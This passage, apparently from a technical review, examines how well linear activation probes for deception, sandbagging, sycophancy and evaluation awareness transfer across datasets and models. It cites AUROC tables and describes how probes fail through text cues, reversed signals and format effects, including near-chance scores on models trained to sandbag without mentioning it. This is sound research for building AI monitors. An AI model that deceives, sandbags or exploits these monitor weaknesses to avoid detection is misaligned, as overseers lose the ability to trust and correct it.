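| New probe's separation on the new data | AUROC, frozen combination | AUROC, combination refitted on the new data |
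|---|---|---|
| 1.5, as in training | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| −1 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

In the second row, the new probe only adds noise, so the frozen combination does worse than the earlier probe alone. In the last row, the new score's relation to the label has reversed. Refitting makes the new probe look useful, but a deployed monitor using the frozen weights would have dropped to 0.76. The refitted figure is still worth computing for diagnosis because it shows that the new score carries information, even though the frozen weights combine it incorrectly.

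Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *The Geometry of Lies*. They computed a "persona direction" by subtracting a model's average activation in honest roles from its average in deceptive roles. They then added the score along a "knowledge direction", which contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. After developing the method on a lie-detection benchmark, they kept it fixed, rebuilt the directions in other models and scored eight datasets from a competition.

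| Detector | Mean AUROC, five benchmark datasets | Mean AUROC, eight competition datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Persona direction | 0.899 | 0.705 |
| Persona and knowledge directions | 0.906 | 0.657 |
| Logistic regression trained on instructed lies | 0.778 | 0.784 |

Adding the knowledge direction made no significant difference on the benchmark and lowered the average in the competition. The ordinary supervised probe went from last place to first. The models changed along with the datasets, so the table doesn't show which change was responsible. However, Al Zami and colleagues designed the knowledge direction and some of the roles after seeing earlier detectors fail on one benchmark dataset, so the benchmark isn't an unbiased test of their method.

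That dataset also shows why a transfer test needs random directions for comparison. The model in it denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, though it has been shown to know them. At the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 2.5% of random directions had AUROCs above 0.926. Almost all the lies are denials and few of the honest answers are, so any direction that happens to respond to the wording of a denial ranks the lies well. A supervised probe still ranked the lies well on this data, with an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

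*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* varies the source and the style of the texts separately. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on instructed lies scored 1.00 on its own kind of text, 0.460 on deception in role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. Moving the probe to the target dataset's best layer and retraining it there did not help on average. The paper concludes that different types of deception occupy disjoint regions. The score of 0.147 doesn't fit that conclusion, because a direction unrelated to the label should score about 0.5. The probe detected something whose relation to the label had reversed, as in the last row of the first table.

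The same paper had the model answer in eight styles, such as pirate and sarcastic. These changes in style reduced the 27B model's probes to chance performance. Probes trained with four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four, so more varied training data fixed the sensitivity to style. It may not fix the sensitivity to source, because a system prompt still induced the deception in every style.

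*Rift* (2026) reports more successful transfer. Its deception probes had a mean AUROC of 0.873 when the template for eliciting lies changed within one model family. Transfer between model families was more fragile once text lengths were matched.

### Predicting transfer from the angle between probes

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trains a probe on each of several domains and tests it on the others. Five domains contain true and false claims, with one domain each for definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical claims. A sixth contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question for the one the user prefers. In a seventh, the user asks for dishonest statements, so a true statement goes against the request and counts as the lie. The study also tests the probes on insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

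In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five types of truth worked well on one another's domains but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and inverted lies. The probe trained on inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. A probe trained on all domains did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. One direction can therefore work for all the domains, but this was not a test on new data, because the joint probe was trained on texts from every domain.

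The study then measures how well the similarity between two probes predicts the first probe's AUROC on the second probe's domain. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation, and the covariance-weighted version described earlier explained 98%. When Al Zami and colleagues compared persona directions built from different families of questions, they found the same ordering but a smaller gap, 41% versus 67%. They also point out that if the reference probe is nearly perfect, the weighted cosine is close to the other probe's separation of the classes. In that case, the 98% is less surprising, because the similarity and the AUROC measure nearly the same thing.

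*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites a correlation of 0.59 between ordinary cosine similarity and transfer, reported by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Ordinary cosine similarity therefore explains 35% of the variation in transfer (0.59 squared), the figure to compare with 56% and 98%.

Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly, using seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets were the exception, with a similarity above 0.7 and good transfer in both directions. They conclude that the "geometry of truth" depends on the task and that training on a mixture of tasks doesn't overcome this.

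Two experiments support that conclusion. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A probe trained on the seventh dataset's labels but restricted to the span of the other six probes also did much worse. The second experiment is more relevant to redundancy because it shows that the part of the new direction outside the earlier span helps prediction.

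The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it performed only slightly worse than the separate probes, much like the joint probe in the later study. In both studies, a single direction worked when the training data included the target domain. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore argues that poor transfer between pairs doesn't prove that no general direction exists, since training on one domain may fail to find it. The labels also differ. A wrong answer to a quiz question may be an honest mistake, whereas the sycophancy labels come from comparing the model's statement with its own earlier answer.

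Later work continues to find low cosine similarities between tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports cosine similarities of at most 0.31 between correctness directions for three question sets in five models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between cosine similarity and transfer, but with only six transfers, the 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.98. It also raises the question of whether the low similarities between datasets reflect different kinds of hallucination or different templates and labelling conventions.

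### The objection to subtraction

If several probes for related behaviours share a component, that component may be the part that works on new data, while the remainder reflects details specific to one dataset. Orthogonalisation would then remove the useful part.

Suppose each dataset gives a probe direction g + sᵢ, where g is the effect of deception common to all the datasets and sᵢ is specific to dataset i. The vectors g and sᵢ all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. On a new dataset, deception shifts the activations by 2 units along g only, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction.

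| Direction tested | Retained share | AUROC on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| New probe, unchanged | 1 | 0.84 |
| Remainder after subtracting one earlier probe | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Remainder after subtracting ten earlier probes | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With ten earlier probes, the new direction keeps more than half of its squared length but almost none of its ability to transfer.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* performs a similar subtraction on real activations. It uses iterative nullspace projection on all domains together to find several general directions. It then removes directions shared by some of the domains and trains new probes on each domain separately. These new probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

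The procedure partly causes the failure to transfer, because it keeps removing directions until little cross-domain information is left. But accurate directions still remained within each domain, which the procedure did not guarantee. A team could easily mistake one of these directions for a valuable new probe, since it is perpendicular to the general probes and predicts well on held-out texts.

However, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along most of these directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones on factual questions, so the directions are not all meaningless details. Steering along the general direction, which transfers best for detection, slightly reduced that preference.

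In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) keep only the shared components instead of subtracting them. They had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive and seven honest personas and computed the personas' principal components, as in the work on the Assistant Axis. They did the same for five sycophantic and five non-sycophantic personas. They reduced each test text to its positions on the first three components and trained logistic regression on those positions. They compared this probe with probes on the full activation, a random subspace and the principal components of the training dataset.

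They used five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, training on one at a time and testing on the others. The persona components improved AUROC for most pairs of different datasets, with the largest gains where the full probe had transferred poorly. Some scores fell when the training and test texts came from the same dataset, which would be expected if the discarded components held dataset-specific detail. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic personas also improved many transfers between the two behaviours, which suggests that the overlap between them is useful for detection.

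The improvement did not carry over to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe on the three published components averaged 0.639 on datasets it was not trained on, compared with 0.732 for a probe on the full activation. With ten more roles, the components reached 0.866, and a single persona direction, which used no labelled lies, reached 0.916. But in Qwen2.5-72B, the extended persona direction averaged 0.453, below the full probe's 0.559.

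The personas also don't seem essential to finding the shared part. When Al Zami and colleagues left out the dataset of denials, a Llama probe trained on the other available datasets combined scored 0.915, nearly the same as the persona direction's 0.917.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested which parts of a dataset's variation help a probe transfer to other datasets. They computed the first 100 principal components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on a role-play deception dataset, selected a subset, and trained a probe on the same dataset using only that subset. They then tested the probe on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging.

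| Components available to the probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation (baseline) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the test domain | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The third dataset, in which a model confirms or denies insider trading, was less informative because the baseline already reached 0.874. The last row of the table is an upper bound because the components were chosen using labelled texts from the target domain. For the middle row, a language model read the role-play texts at each end of a component, described the contrast and judged whether it would apply elsewhere. Choosing components this way closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging, without any target data.

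Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse than the upper bound on both datasets. Choosing those with the most weight in the original probe did about as well as the baseline, so a probe's most heavily weighted components can be the ones that fail to transfer. The useful components varied with the target dataset, and only five appeared in the best subsets for more than one dataset. This is evidence against a single "transferable" component that a team could protect for every dataset.

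These studies support a limited form of the objection. A component that probes share across independently built datasets is a good candidate for transfer. But if the probes share a comparison set or a template, their common component may be an artefact, as may have happened with the 55 harmfulness probes. Subtracting it could then improve transfer.

The team can keep the original probe for detection and use the remainder only to check whether the probe adds new signal. The original score and the remainder's score are equally useful when combined with the earlier scores, so this doesn't worsen prediction, but deploying the remainder alone is risky.

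Testing the original probe and models A and B on the new data, without refitting any of them, helps to interpret the result. If the original probe transfers but B does not beat A there, the earlier probes probably already captured the part that transfers. If B beats A only on the familiar data, the added signal was specific to that dataset.

### When one name covers several quantities

A frozen probe can also fail because the new dataset uses the same label name for something different. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models. The measures included how well a model distinguishes transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, how well a probe reads this distinction from the model's activations, and how much the framing of a harmful request changes the model's willingness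 to comply.

Only one of the 15 pairs among the six measures had a significant correlation. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts were less influenced by the framing of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.79. Skill at recognising them had a correlation of only −0.11 with the probe's performance.

These correlations compare models rather than texts, so they don't show that the measures correspond to separate directions within any one model. With only 32 to 36 models per comparison, a correlation also had to exceed about 0.34 in absolute value to be significant, so weaker relationships could have gone undetected. Even so, a team can't assume that a probe validated on one measure will predict another.

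Format explains part of the disagreement. Nayan and colleagues used a dataset that pairs each prompt format (benchmark or casual) with each purpose (evaluation or real use). Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on this dataset. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which introduced the design, found that standard probes also fail when the format is transplanted.

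A probe that Nayan and colleagues trained on one set of questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on versions that changed only the wording, including versions on which a model's own accuracy fell below chance. A team that tests only for robustness to paraphrase could therefore have a probe that still depends on the format. The team should record what each dataset's label refers to before interpreting a failed transfer.

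### Probes that detect text cues

Suppose a team trains a sandbagging probe on conversations in which the system prompt tells the model to underperform. The probe may detect that instruction rather than sandbagging. If the team's earlier probes don't respond to the instruction, the new direction can be almost perpendicular to them, with a retained share near 1. Since the instruction appears in every positive text, the direction will also be stable across refits and clearly different from directions fitted to shuffled labels.

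None of these tests changes the relation between the cue and the behaviour, so a conspicuous cue can pass them even more easily than the behaviour itself. In the earlier example with 200 texts per class, a behaviour that shifted the average activation by 4 units gave refits with a cosine similarity of 0.28. A cue that shifts it by 20 units would give 400/(400 + 41) = 0.91. The probe would also pass the comparison of models A and B on held-out texts, because they contain the same instruction. Steering along the probe's direction might even make the model underperform, because the model responds to the instruction.

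*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after filtering out tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The paper also tests probes on models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it. These probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluations.

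The activations may still contain other traces of the behaviour despite the drop. The model may decide to underperform in its written reasoning, so filtering that reasoning out can remove real evidence along with the giveaway. The specially trained models may also represent the behaviour differently. But a probe that scores 0.51 on that kind of sandbagging is useless for monitoring it.

Removing cues can also create new ones. In *The Illusion of Intent*, deleting highly predictive words from prompts lowered the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. If the deletion had only removed information, the AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5. A value below 0.10 means that the probes nearly always scored harmless edited prompts as more malicious than malicious ones, perhaps because the editing affected the two groups differently.

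Removing a cue statistically has a similar problem when the cue and the label always vary together. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B and obtained 100% accuracy, with well-separated groups of activations. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed variation linked to the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. But each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so removing the source also removed the label. The result shows that format and reasoning can't be separated in these data, which is a weaker conclusion than the title's.

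A better test keeps the text constant while the label varies. Al Zami and colleagues selected 190 replies from Llama that all read "I do not know the answer." In 78 of them the model did know the answer, so the reply was a lie. The persona direction scored 0.721, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733, so most of its apparent success on the full dataset came from the wording of denials. The knowledge direction scored 0.793, which is consistent with it measuring what the model knows. However, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the score may partly reflect the topic.

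When the lies come from a fine-tuned model, the same researchers also run the original model on the transcripts. If the original model's activations separate lies from honest answers too, the text alone can explain the probe's success. For a Llama model fine-tuned to hide that it knows the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 on the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.629 on the original's. The first score was only slightly above the upper limit for random directions, 0.824. In a Mistral model fine-tuned the same way, the direction scored only 0.440.
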